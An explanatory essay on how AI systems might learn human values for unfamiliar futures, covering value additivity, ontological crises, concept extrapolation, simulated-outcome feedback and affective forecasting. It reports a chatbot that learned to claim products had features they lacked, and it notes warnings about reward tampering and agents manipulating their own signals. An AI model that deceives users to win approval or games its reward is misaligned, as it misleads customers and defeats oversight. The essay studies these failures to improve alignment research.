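Suppose two medicines, taken in doses x and y, each help patients, and every patient on record took only one of them. The functions x + y and x + y − xy fit all the records equally well, because xy is zero whenever either dose is zero. If a patient takes 5 of each, x + y gives a score of 10 and x + y − xy gives −15. A learner biased towards simple functions would choose x + y, which is right only if the medicines don't interact.

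Trying the combination would reveal the difference, but a trial at low doses could miss it. At doses of 0.1 each, the functions give 0.2 and 0.19. If raters compared that result with no medicine, a researcher would need about 160,000 answers to tell the functions apart with reasonable confidence. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing every pair doesn't rule out an interaction among three features. The functions x + y + z and x + y + z − xyz agree whenever any feature is zero, but at (5, 5, 5) they give 15 and −110.

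The philosopher G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and called the exceptions organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives some everyday examples. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't.

### Does a feature count the same way everywhere?

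Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who, for the same reason, does nothing as his cousin accidentally drowns in front of him. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

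Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments assume each factor makes a separate contribution that is added to the rest. Suppose instead that the total is x + y − xy. If a tester holds y at 1, the total is 1 whatever x is, so x seems not to matter. But with y at 0, each unit of x adds 1, and with y at 5, each unit of x subtracts 4. Similarly, some other feature of the cases in Rachels's pair may cancel a difference that matters elsewhere. A developer makes the same kind of inference by measuring the weight of freedom with carefully matched comparisons and then using that weight everywhere.

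Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side, according to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*. He calls this holism about reasons. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, he discusses Derek Parfit's example of a well-off group to which other people are added, whose lives are worth living but less good, without affecting anyone in the original group. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature but denied that it made the outcome worse, because it came about only through the addition of people. A value model with a fixed penalty for inequality would apply the same penalty here as in a society where the rich had robbed the poor.

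One reply from defenders of stable moral features draws on W. D. Ross, who thought that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always count the same way, even when something more important outweighs them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains that he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Ross's view fixes the sign of each feature's contribution to a weighted sum, but not its size. A value model based on it could therefore always count lost freedom against the institution and still not determine whether that loss outweighs the comfort.

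Garrett Cullity's part of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* describes a middle position called weak particularism. On this view, some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Causing an animal to suffer, for example, might always count against an act. This would help a value model a good deal, provided someone could specify which features are stable.

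Another objection to holism is that it makes everything equally important in principle. If any feature can be a reason in the right context, the colour of shoelaces has the same standing as pain. Some holists answer that pain is a reason by default, unless something stops it from being one. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. A learner also needs something like a default, because otherwise nothing it learned about pain in familiar cases would carry over to a new case.

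Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that apparent interactions show we chose the wrong features. For example, happiness may seem good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, in which case we can't value happiness and virtue separately and add the results. But if what matters is that people get what they deserve, we can count that as a feature and go back to adding values. He treats additivity as a constraint on how to think systematically about value, not as a discovery about it.

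Schwarz's method always works in a formal sense. The function x + y − xy becomes a weighted sum if we add xy as a feature with a weight of −1. Reward models for language can do this too, because their final layer takes a weighted sum of features computed by the rest of the network, which could include interactions like xy. But xy was zero for every patient who took only one medicine, so those patients' records don't constrain its weight. We can describe people's values as a sum once we know how they judge combinations, but choosing better features doesn't tell us how they would judge a combination they have never encountered.

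### Too much of one thing, and things nobody listed

Even if features don't interact, an option can have more of one feature than anyone has experienced. Suppose raters have judged rooms between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius, and each extra degree added a point. A weighted sum then scores a room at 60 degrees 40 points above one at 20, but a curve that rises to 21 degrees and then falls steeply fits the same ratings. A developer would correct the weighted sum because people can't live at 60 degrees, but nobody knows what the curve looks like for a life of 10,000 years, or for a pleasure far stronger than any that people have felt.

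Optimising a weighted sum makes this worse. If each unit of comfort adds the same amount at every level, more comfort never stops being worth the resources it takes. A system will therefore increase whichever feature adds the most to the sum per unit of resources as far as it can.

Some features that matter may also be missing from the data because people take them for granted. Suppose every option the raters saw let people change their minds later, so this feature always had the value 1. It then cancels out of every comparison. If the learner starts with a weight of zero on the feature, the weight stays at zero, because each adjustment is proportional to the difference between the two options' values on it. An institution that nobody can leave has the value 0 on this feature, but the learner doesn't score it any lower for that.

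Other features are missing because they don't exist yet. Someone who listed everything valuable in life before anyone had made music would have left music off the list, and a value model built on that list would have assigned no value to a concert hall. Adding features to the list helps only with those someone can think of. A network that learns its own features doesn't need a list, but it has the same problem.

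### When the world turns out to be different

A feature can also lose its meaning when an agent's ontology, its model of the world, changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this problem. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can make any plans.

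One way out is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may manipulate the signal. He proposes instead to translate each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The new value of a state s is then

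U_new(s) = the sum, over old states t, of P(t | s) × U_old(t)

To choose the probabilities P(t | s), he looks for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. A state in the new model is translated into the old one, the old model predicts the result of an action, and that result is translated back. The translated result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program starts with random translations and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch.

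De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle square with either of the two old middle squares. The last column below shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the old third square.

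| New square, from the left | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the right end, as expected. An agent that wanted the old third square goes to the new fourth one. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" describe the same square in a corridor of four, but different squares in a corridor of five. The translation maps the old square to the new second from the right because that square behaves most like the old one in the agent's predictions. But the designer might have chosen the old square because it had a window, and the shape of the corridor contains no information about that.

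De Blanc presented the method as a starting point and called it ad hoc. It is defined only for simple models and is too slow for large ones. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

### Extending a definition

People regularly value new options by breaking them into familiar features. According to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), death was defined before the twentieth century as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Medicine then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two following. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and might have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

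Franklin and colleagues, who include Stuart Armstrong, think that all concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features. They call it model splintering when the features stop occurring together and the old label no longer fits well. Concept extrapolation means extending the label to these new cases while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Energy in Newton's physics led to energy in relativity, but the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel.

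Armstrong's essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* distinguishes between extending a concept and extending a rule that fits the same known examples. In its example, people have seen only small black dogs, and no other small black objects. Pointing at these dogs is enough to teach a child what a dog is. The rule "small and black" also picks out every dog they know, and Armstrong calls such a rule a distinction. When these people travel and meet white poodles and black rocks, the child's idea of a dog extends to the poodles, while the distinction extends to the rocks.

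Plato is said to have defined humans as featherless bipeds, and to have added "with broad flat nails" after Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Plato evidently didn't wonder whether the chicken might be human, so Armstrong concludes that he had been using an idea of humanity learned from examples, and that "featherless biped" was only a distinction that had worked in Athens.

Armstrong thinks neural networks typically learn distinctions. Franklin and colleagues mention a program that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images but was recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Yet networks don't always do this, since the language models that switched between judging claims by truth and by plausibility had evidently learned something about both.

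The child's extension of "dog" is better because dogs resemble one another in hundreds of ways that rocks don't share. It is less clear that everything we call freedom has so much in common. Armstrong acknowledges that a set of examples may have several natural extensions, and that the result can depend on the order in which new cases arrive. People who know only small black dogs and next meet wolves might count wolves as dogs, and then form a category of dog-wolves that they would not have formed if they had met all the animals at once. A commenter found order-dependence plausible in general but this example unconvincing.

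### Letting the new cases show what has come apart

When correlated features stop occurring together, Armstrong wants a system to produce several possible interpretations of its reward instead of continuing with one. In an example from the interview, every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". A system that gains the power to edit the words can make pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". Its interpretations should then include both a reward for the smile and a reward for the word.

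There may be far too many candidate rules. In another test, each image shows one digit above another, and the training images always contain two zeros or two ones. People see two possible rules, reading the top digit or reading the bottom one. But a rule could also rely on any curve in either digit, so hundreds of rules fit. Armstrong found that unlabeled images help. From many images with a zero above a one, the program can learn that whole digits vary separately while the curves within a digit stay together, which leaves the two rules people see.

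This is useful because it needs no human verdicts on the new images. A system with a good model of the world could similarly work out that comfort and freedom no longer go together in the institution, and ask people about that but not about wind patterns. It would still need their answer. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He found encouragement in history, where people got from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which those who wrote the phrase had not intended. That looks like success to people who share the resulting view, but they have no independent standard to check it against.

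### Can language models choose the relevant concepts?

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a research programme or company to build this ability into AI systems. Armstrong now calls the ability value generalisation and divides it into three tasks: noticing that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, choosing the relevant concepts, and weighing them to reach a decision. Someone judging the semi-sentient teddy bears would notice that neither "toy" nor "pet" quite fits, consider what else might apply, such as rules about human tissue, and then decide.

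He argues that this is harder than extending concepts in science, because scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful, as biologists did with the idea of a vital force that makes things alive. A system with the goal of preventing suffering can't drop the concept of suffering if its new model of the world doesn't include it. It has to find something else to fill that role in its goal, and observation alone doesn't determine what.

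Armstrong thinks language models are good at weighing concepts, because they can draw on a large philosophical literature, but bad at choosing which concepts to weigh. They tend to accept the terms in which someone describes a case. A description that leaves out the central facts can make slavery sound ideal or a loving relationship sound like slavery. A system that only weighs the concepts it is given will reason soundly from such a description and still reach the wrong verdict.

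His evidence for this is one exchange with Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic. He retold the story of Plato and Diogenes without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model defended the fellow's humanity. It recognised the resemblance to the old story and suggested that the listener should have looked for a plucked bird instead, but it didn't consider that the fellow might be one.

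This is thin evidence for a general weakness. Armstrong reports one answer from one model and didn't put the question to people, many of whom would probably also take "one of his fellows" to mean a person. He accepts that the wording was misleading and says that was the point, since a system will have to cope with people who describe things dishonestly. That requirement is fair, but a test of it needs to compare how well the system and people cope.

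One commenter blamed a lack of information, since people who watched Diogenes could see the chicken while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that a system trained to describe scenes would solve this problem, but that such systems also fail when they meet something new, which he called the main reason self-driving cars still need human oversight. Another commenter argued that language models learn from human writing and copy human psychology, so their values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain where people would also have to stop and think. A third agreed that the models generalise worse than people but thought critics exaggerate the gap.

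Armstrong admits that his case rests on a judgment call that all these failures have enough in common to be treated as one problem. He also admits that both sides can read the record as support, since optimists see each fixed failure as progress and he sees it as a patch. A benchmark won't easily settle this, because a model can also pass if it has seen enough similar cases. His company's software learned to tell tanks from dark skies after training on photographs in which every tank stood under clouds. But he points out that an ordinary image classifier trained on enough pictures of tanks in all weathers could do the same without extrapolating.

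## Can people give feedback on futures that have not happened?

Knowing what comfort and freedom are worth in familiar lives doesn't settle what an untried combination of them is worth. But people can judge things they have only heard about or seen in a simulation. Developers could therefore show raters a description or simulation of the all-providing institution before anyone builds it, and add their judgments to the training data.

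### Composing the questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate the value of such questions with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading towards people and the driver can divert it onto another track. One driver wants as few deaths as possible, and another thinks it wrong to steer a train at anybody. They do the same thing whenever one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. They differ only when both tracks have people on them and the current one has more, which hardly ever happens. Reddy and colleagues designed a method called ReQueST to compose such cases and ask about them:

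1. An agent takes random actions in its training environment, without a user, and records what happens.
2. A program fits two models to these records. A generative model produces plausible starting situations, and a dynamics model predicts what follows from an action. Together they make a simulator.
3. The program uses the simulator to compose a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions.
4. The user labels each step of the trajectory good, neutral or unsafe.
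5. Several neural networks retrain on all the labels so far, and their average becomes the reward model. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. The agent starts work, using the dynamics model to predict the results of its actions and the reward model to score them.

The program composes a separate trajectory for each of four criteria.

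| What the trajectory maximises | Why the user's label is useful |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | The label is likely to change the scores |
| Predicted reward | It exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates |
| Predicted penalty | It adds examples of danger, which ordinary data seldom contain |
| Distance from the trajectories already labelled | It covers cases where the networks' disagreement is a poor guide |

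A trajectory can be informative and still make no sense to the user. The program therefore looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the criteria, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism matters. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one trajectory is a thousand times less probable than another. Their log probabilities differ by about 6.9, so the program picks the rarer one only if its J is at least 0.69 higher. With a high λ, the program would never ask about the institution, because nothing like it occurs in ordinary life. With λ at zero, it might ask about a life that nobody could make sense of. The best setting varied in the experiments. A low λ was essential when the agent later faced very different situations. In a car-racing game, freely composed trajectories were incomprehensible, and the method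 worked best when every frame had to follow from the last.

In one experiment, an agent started in the lower left corner of a square during training, with a trap in the upper right, and later had to start from the upper right. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents failed 75 percent of the time when users labelled only what happened during training. When the starting corner stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than this second method and sometimes did worse.

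These results show that correct labels in the right places help a great deal, but not that people can provide them, because the "users" were programs that knew the true reward. The simulators also already covered the cases that were new to the reward model. For the square, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the ordinary training data contained only 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4, but the generative model had trained on all ten. Nobody has records of life in the institution from which to build such a simulator.

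### Real people in a learned simulator

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with human contractors. An agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a neural network learned from their recordings to simulate video of what the agent would see. Contractors then watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well things were going at every moment. Labeling 700 clips took only 10 hours, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 clips. The simulator therefore needed far more data than the reward model, which learned from the curves.

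The resulting agent collected two apples on average. Over training and testing, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which collected all three apples but needed more than 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge. Nearly all of ReQueST's falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of those falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe, although its simulator had been trained without any examples of falls. The contractors' low scores for getting close to the edge were enough to teach the agent to avoid it.

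This kind of feedback works only when danger comes gradually. In an example from Rahtz and colleagues, a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, and nothing looks wrong until it opens its grip. Similarly, a society might become less free gradually, with warning signs, or its people might lose the power to object in a single step.

The contractors also had instructions to give higher scores nearer an apple and negative scores near the edge, so they didn't have to decide what was valuable. The experiment showed that people can apply a known standard to simulated scenes, which is easier than working out what they think of a new way of life.

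### Judging the outcome instead of the advice

A rater who sees only a proposal has to predict how it will turn out as well as decide how good that would be. A system trained on the rater's approval can earn it by making the prediction too rosy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give feedback. They distinguish two quantities:

- foresight value: the average value of the outcomes that the rater expects after talking to the AI system
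- hindsight value: the average value of the outcomes that a simulator predicts without seeing the conversation

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set that has it is worth 1 to her, and a set that lacks it is worth −1. One particular set has a 30 percent chance of having it, but a chatbot assures her that it does, and she becomes 95 percent sure. The foresight value, which uses her 95 percent, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so she is pleased with the chatbot. The hindsight value, which uses the 30 percent chance, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The two values differ only because the predictions differ, since her tastes are the same in both.

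Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping version, the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome, and chose the more satisfactory of two conversations. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, it scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

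One chatbot trained on immediate feedback got a satisfaction score of 0.97 from the simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases were worth −0.71 on average. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the chatbot was trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average purchase was worth 0.18. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one chatbot from another pair.

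| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product suited them (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings could hardly have shown which one served them better.

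Shopping is an easy case because the researchers gave each customer a requirement, and the outcome only had to show whether the product met it. A simulation of the institution could show raters that its residents are calm and make no decisions. Raters would still have to judge how good such a life is, and they may mispredict how they would feel living it.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that their method tolerates errors in the simulator, because the chatbot's words can't influence those errors. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the small model behind the chatbot, which simulated outcomes less accurately. The average purchase was then worth 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than −0.71.

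This protects against a chatbot that talks raters into false hopes, but a system can also benefit from errors it didn't cause. Suppose the simulator accurately shows one institution's value as 6, but makes another worth 2 look like an 8 because it leaves out boredom. Raters who judge the simulations perfectly will prefer the second. A system trained on their verdicts will learn to propose options that look better in the simulator than they are, and a wider search will find more of them.

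The simulation may also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. Suppose the rewards at each step lie in a range of width D, and γ is again the discount factor. Stopping after N steps then changes the estimated difference between two courses of action by at most

D × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

Let each step be a year and D be 1. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible difference over all time is 10. Simulating ten years leaves up to 3.1 of it undetermined, and simulating fifty years leaves less than 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible difference is 100, and simulating fifty years still leaves up to 60 undetermined. These limits cover only what happens after the simulation stops. Errors within the simulation add to this, and they probably grow as the simulation moves further from its training data.

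*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers already rely too much on short-term signals such as conversation ratings. It examines possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity. A simulated afternoon in the institution could show that the residents are cheerful without revealing that they have lost the ability to run their own lives.

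### Asking about the cases that divide the models

Raters' time is limited, so it makes sense to ask them about cases where value models disagree despite fitting the same data. Retraining the same network several times may not reveal these cases, because every copy may learn the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead trains the models to differ.

In Lee and colleagues' running example, every training picture of a cow has grass behind it and every picture of a camel has sand, so a classifier can succeed by using either the animal or the background. They train one network with several output layers, called heads, that make separate predictions. Every head has to classify the labelled pictures correctly. On a separate set of unlabelled pictures, which includes cows on sand, training also pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so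 that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding the heads just for disagreeing would not work as well, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would still be using the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most (a single cow in the desert could be enough), and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

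They tested this on photographs of birds. In the training data, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose between the two raised this only to 36 percent. Two heads trained to differ, with the better one chosen in the same way, scored 82.4 percent. With four labels from the new pictures, the method beat two others that had 128.

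For the comfort example, this suggests asking raters to choose between a familiar life and one with the same comfort but less freedom, because the value models c, f and 2c − f agree on every familiar life.

| Value model | Familiar life (c = 5, f = 5) | Less free life (c = 5, f = 2) | Predicted share choosing the less free life |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| f | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| 2c − f | 5 | 8 | 95% |

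The three models predict that about 10, 1 and 19 out of 20 people would choose the less free life, so this one question would distinguish the models without anyone having to imagine the institution.

Choosing the questions on which trained models disagree most doesn't separate models that nobody trained. The curved function from the original example predicts that 43 percent will choose the less free life, while c predicts 50 percent, and twenty answers are too few to distinguish the two. A program that had both models would ask about the institution itself, where they differ most. Since value models tend to disagree most about extreme options, this method often selects questions about the lives that raters know least about.

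ReQueST's measure of disagreement could miss the problem. Its networks differ only in their random seeds, like the ordinary ensembles that did badly with the birds, so they could all give the institution the same score, and no disagreement would prompt a question. ReQueST's search for novel trajectories might still find the institution.

Lee and colleagues also need unlabelled examples in which the features do not appear together. Photographs of cows on sand already exist, so someone only has to collect them. But a person or a simulator has to create examples of a new way of life, and can include only the differences that the person thinks of or the simulator can represent.

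### What a description leaves out

Raters judge a description of the institution, not the institution itself. Suppose the description covers the meals, the medical care and the fact that residents make no decisions, but doesn't mention whether they can leave. Raters would then approve or reject the institution depending on what they assume about leaving. Asking more people wouldn't help, because an institution that residents can leave and one that they can't would have the same description and get the same average score. This is another case of partial identifiability, caused by the description rather than by the world.

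A longer description of a possible future leaves fewer details open, but eventually it becomes too long for anyone to take in. The writer has to choose what to include, which requires already knowing which features might matter. If a language model writes the description, its choices may partly reflect dystopian novels it was trained on.

Showing what happens has the same weakness. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended one for $950, which the customer bought, and didn't mention another with adjustable racks for $770. The outcome shown during training revealed whether a purchase had the required feature, but not what the alternatives were like, so a chatbot could do well without mentioning them. Similarly, raters who see only a pleasant year in the institution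 don't see the year they would have had outside it.

### How much the presentation changes the verdict

People can judge the same future differently depending on how it is described. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. One language model uses the answers to write an opening, another predicts how that future would affect the participant, and a third turns the prediction into a plot. As the participant continues the story, a fourth model suggests the next few words, which the participant can accept or ignore.

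In an experiment on science funding, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Comparison groups read a story by an expert on the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. About 1,000 people took part in the first experiment and about 900 in the second. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the people who wrote about the issue scored than the comparison groups.

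| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If support follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means the average person who wrote a story was more supportive than about 71 percent of those who read the expert's. An effect of 0.16 corresponds to 56 percent. Writing a story made the risks feel closer to the same degree for both issues, but it changed people's policy views much more for satellites.

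These effects reflect differences in content as well as wording. The expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, so the two groups learned different facts as well as reading or writing in different ways. The satellite stories were closer in content, and the effect there was larger. The experiments don't show which group judged better. People who wrote about their own lives may have grasped something real that the expert's story left abstract, or a vivid story may have made an unlikely event seem more important than it is.

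On science funding, the system changed the policy views of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, and hardly changed those of people who knew more. On satellites, this pattern was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. If familiarity protects people from the effects of presentation, it can't do so for an option that nobody has tried. Which consequences the system describes also matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the system mostly supplied the concrete details and the participants supplied the emotions, so a description of the institution's gardens would probably evoke different emotions from a description of its locked doors.

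People's judgments about hypothetical cases can also change when the cases are presented the same way. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), members of the public decided who should receive a kidney in made-up cases, and some changed their preferences within days. Their choices alone didn't show whether they had been careless or had reconsidered. The difference matters because a developer should average out carelessness but keep the later answer of someone who reconsidered. The paper suggests also asking people for their reasons.

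Developers could at least measure how much these effects matter for a given option. They could show some raters an account written by a supporter of the institution and other raters an account written by an opponent, ask for their verdicts, and ask again a week later. If nearly everyone rejected the institution both times, that would be good evidence of what people think. If the verdicts depended on who wrote the account, the average verdict would reflect how many accounts of each kind the developers had commissioned.

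### Too many options, and some that nobody can explain

In the shopping experiment, each of a product's eight features could be present, absent or unspecified, which makes 6,561 versions of one television, not counting differences in price. A way of life described by twenty such features would have about 3.5 billion versions. People have to answer fewer questions if the questions are well chosen, but the reward model then has to extrapolate to the versions they didn't judge.

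A system could instead ask about each proposal just before acting on it. This would require far fewer verdicts, and raters could reject options that the reward model had overrated. But they would never see the good options it had underrated, because the system would already have discarded everything with a low score. ReQueST partly avoids this by also showing people the behaviour its reward model scores lowest, though a good option with a middling score could still go unseen.

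Some proposals are too complex for a rater to judge. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transport system and planning a long series of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise even if they see them. Both papers suggest having other AI systems help people evaluate what they see. An assistant could test a transport plan on a million simulated journeys and report which passengers would wait longer. But it would have to leave out most of what it found, and it couldn't choose what to report without knowing what the rater cares about.

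## How well do people judge circumstances they have not lived through?

A rater with a complete and accurate description of the all-providing institution would still have to imagine living there. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast, and they test these forecasts against what people later report. People nearly always know whether an event will feel good or bad, but they usually overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this overestimation the impact bias. They point out that someone who overestimates the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend the money on something else.

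### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted a rating of 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months gave 5.42, about the same as those who had never had a break-up (5.27). Predictions about starting a relationship were more accurate. Single students expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months reported 5.91.

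The forecasts and the reports came from different people, which weakens the comparison. Students who had avoided break-ups may have been the ones who would take them hardest, and some of those who had been through one had presumably ended the relationship themselves. Gilbert and colleagues therefore turned to tenure decisions, since hardly any assistant professor wants to be denied tenure. They asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure, and asked former assistant professors how happy they were.

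| Time since the decision, and outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years, tenure granted | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years, tenure denied | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years, tenure granted | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years, tenure denied | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5. Only seven respondents had been denied tenure that recently, so the true difference could be much larger. Forecasts for the later years were accurate.

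Another study questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Before the result, supporters of the losing candidate rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to fall to 4.07 if they lost. A month after the loss, it was 5.33. Their opinion of the winner, George Bush, had also risen from 2.93 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale, although they had not expected it to change and he had not yet taken office.

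### Where forecasts go wrong

Sometimes people imagine the wrong event. "Going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly through a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People often forget that the version they picture is only one of many. A fuller description of the institution would reduce this error if the writer knew which details mattered.

People also forget that the rest of life will go on around an event, which psychologists call focalism. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested this with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia. Before forecasting how happy they would be after a win, some fans estimated how much time they would spend on ordinary activities, such as classes and meals, on a day soon after a game. The other fans expected a win to raise their happiness by 1.43 points on a nine-point scale, but the day after their team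 won, it was 0.14 below its usual level. Fans who had first considered their other activities expected a rise of only 0.08, and their happiness was 0.54 below usual. With so few fans, the difference between the groups' errors was only marginally significant. But in a larger survey, when fans listed what they had been thinking about a few days after a game, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned football.

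Descriptions of the institution encourage focalism because they concentrate on what is unusual about it. A rater may spend an hour thinking about the loss of freedom, while a resident mostly thinks about lunch, a friend or a sore knee. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes a similar mistake about a familiar difference between ways of life. People in California and the American Midwest reported nearly identical life satisfaction, but both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied on an 11-point scale, apparently because they gave too much weight to the weather.

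Putting options side by side can make this worse. In another study that the Institute describes, students waiting for a random dormitory assignment expected the buildings, which differed a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life, which differed less. When researchers asked them directly, the same students said social life mattered more. A preference comparison also puts two options side by side, so raters may give too much weight to the most visible difference.

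A further cause is that people don't foresee that they will find ways to feel better about a setback. Gilbert and colleagues call this immune neglect, after a "psychological immune system" of excuses, reinterpretations and changes of mind. The voters who warmed to Bush are an example. In laboratory studies, Gilbert and colleagues compared setbacks that are easy to explain away, such as a bad personality report from a fallible computer program, with harder ones, such as the same report from a team of skilled clinicians. Participants expected to feel equally bad in both situations, although the easier excuse helps people recover.

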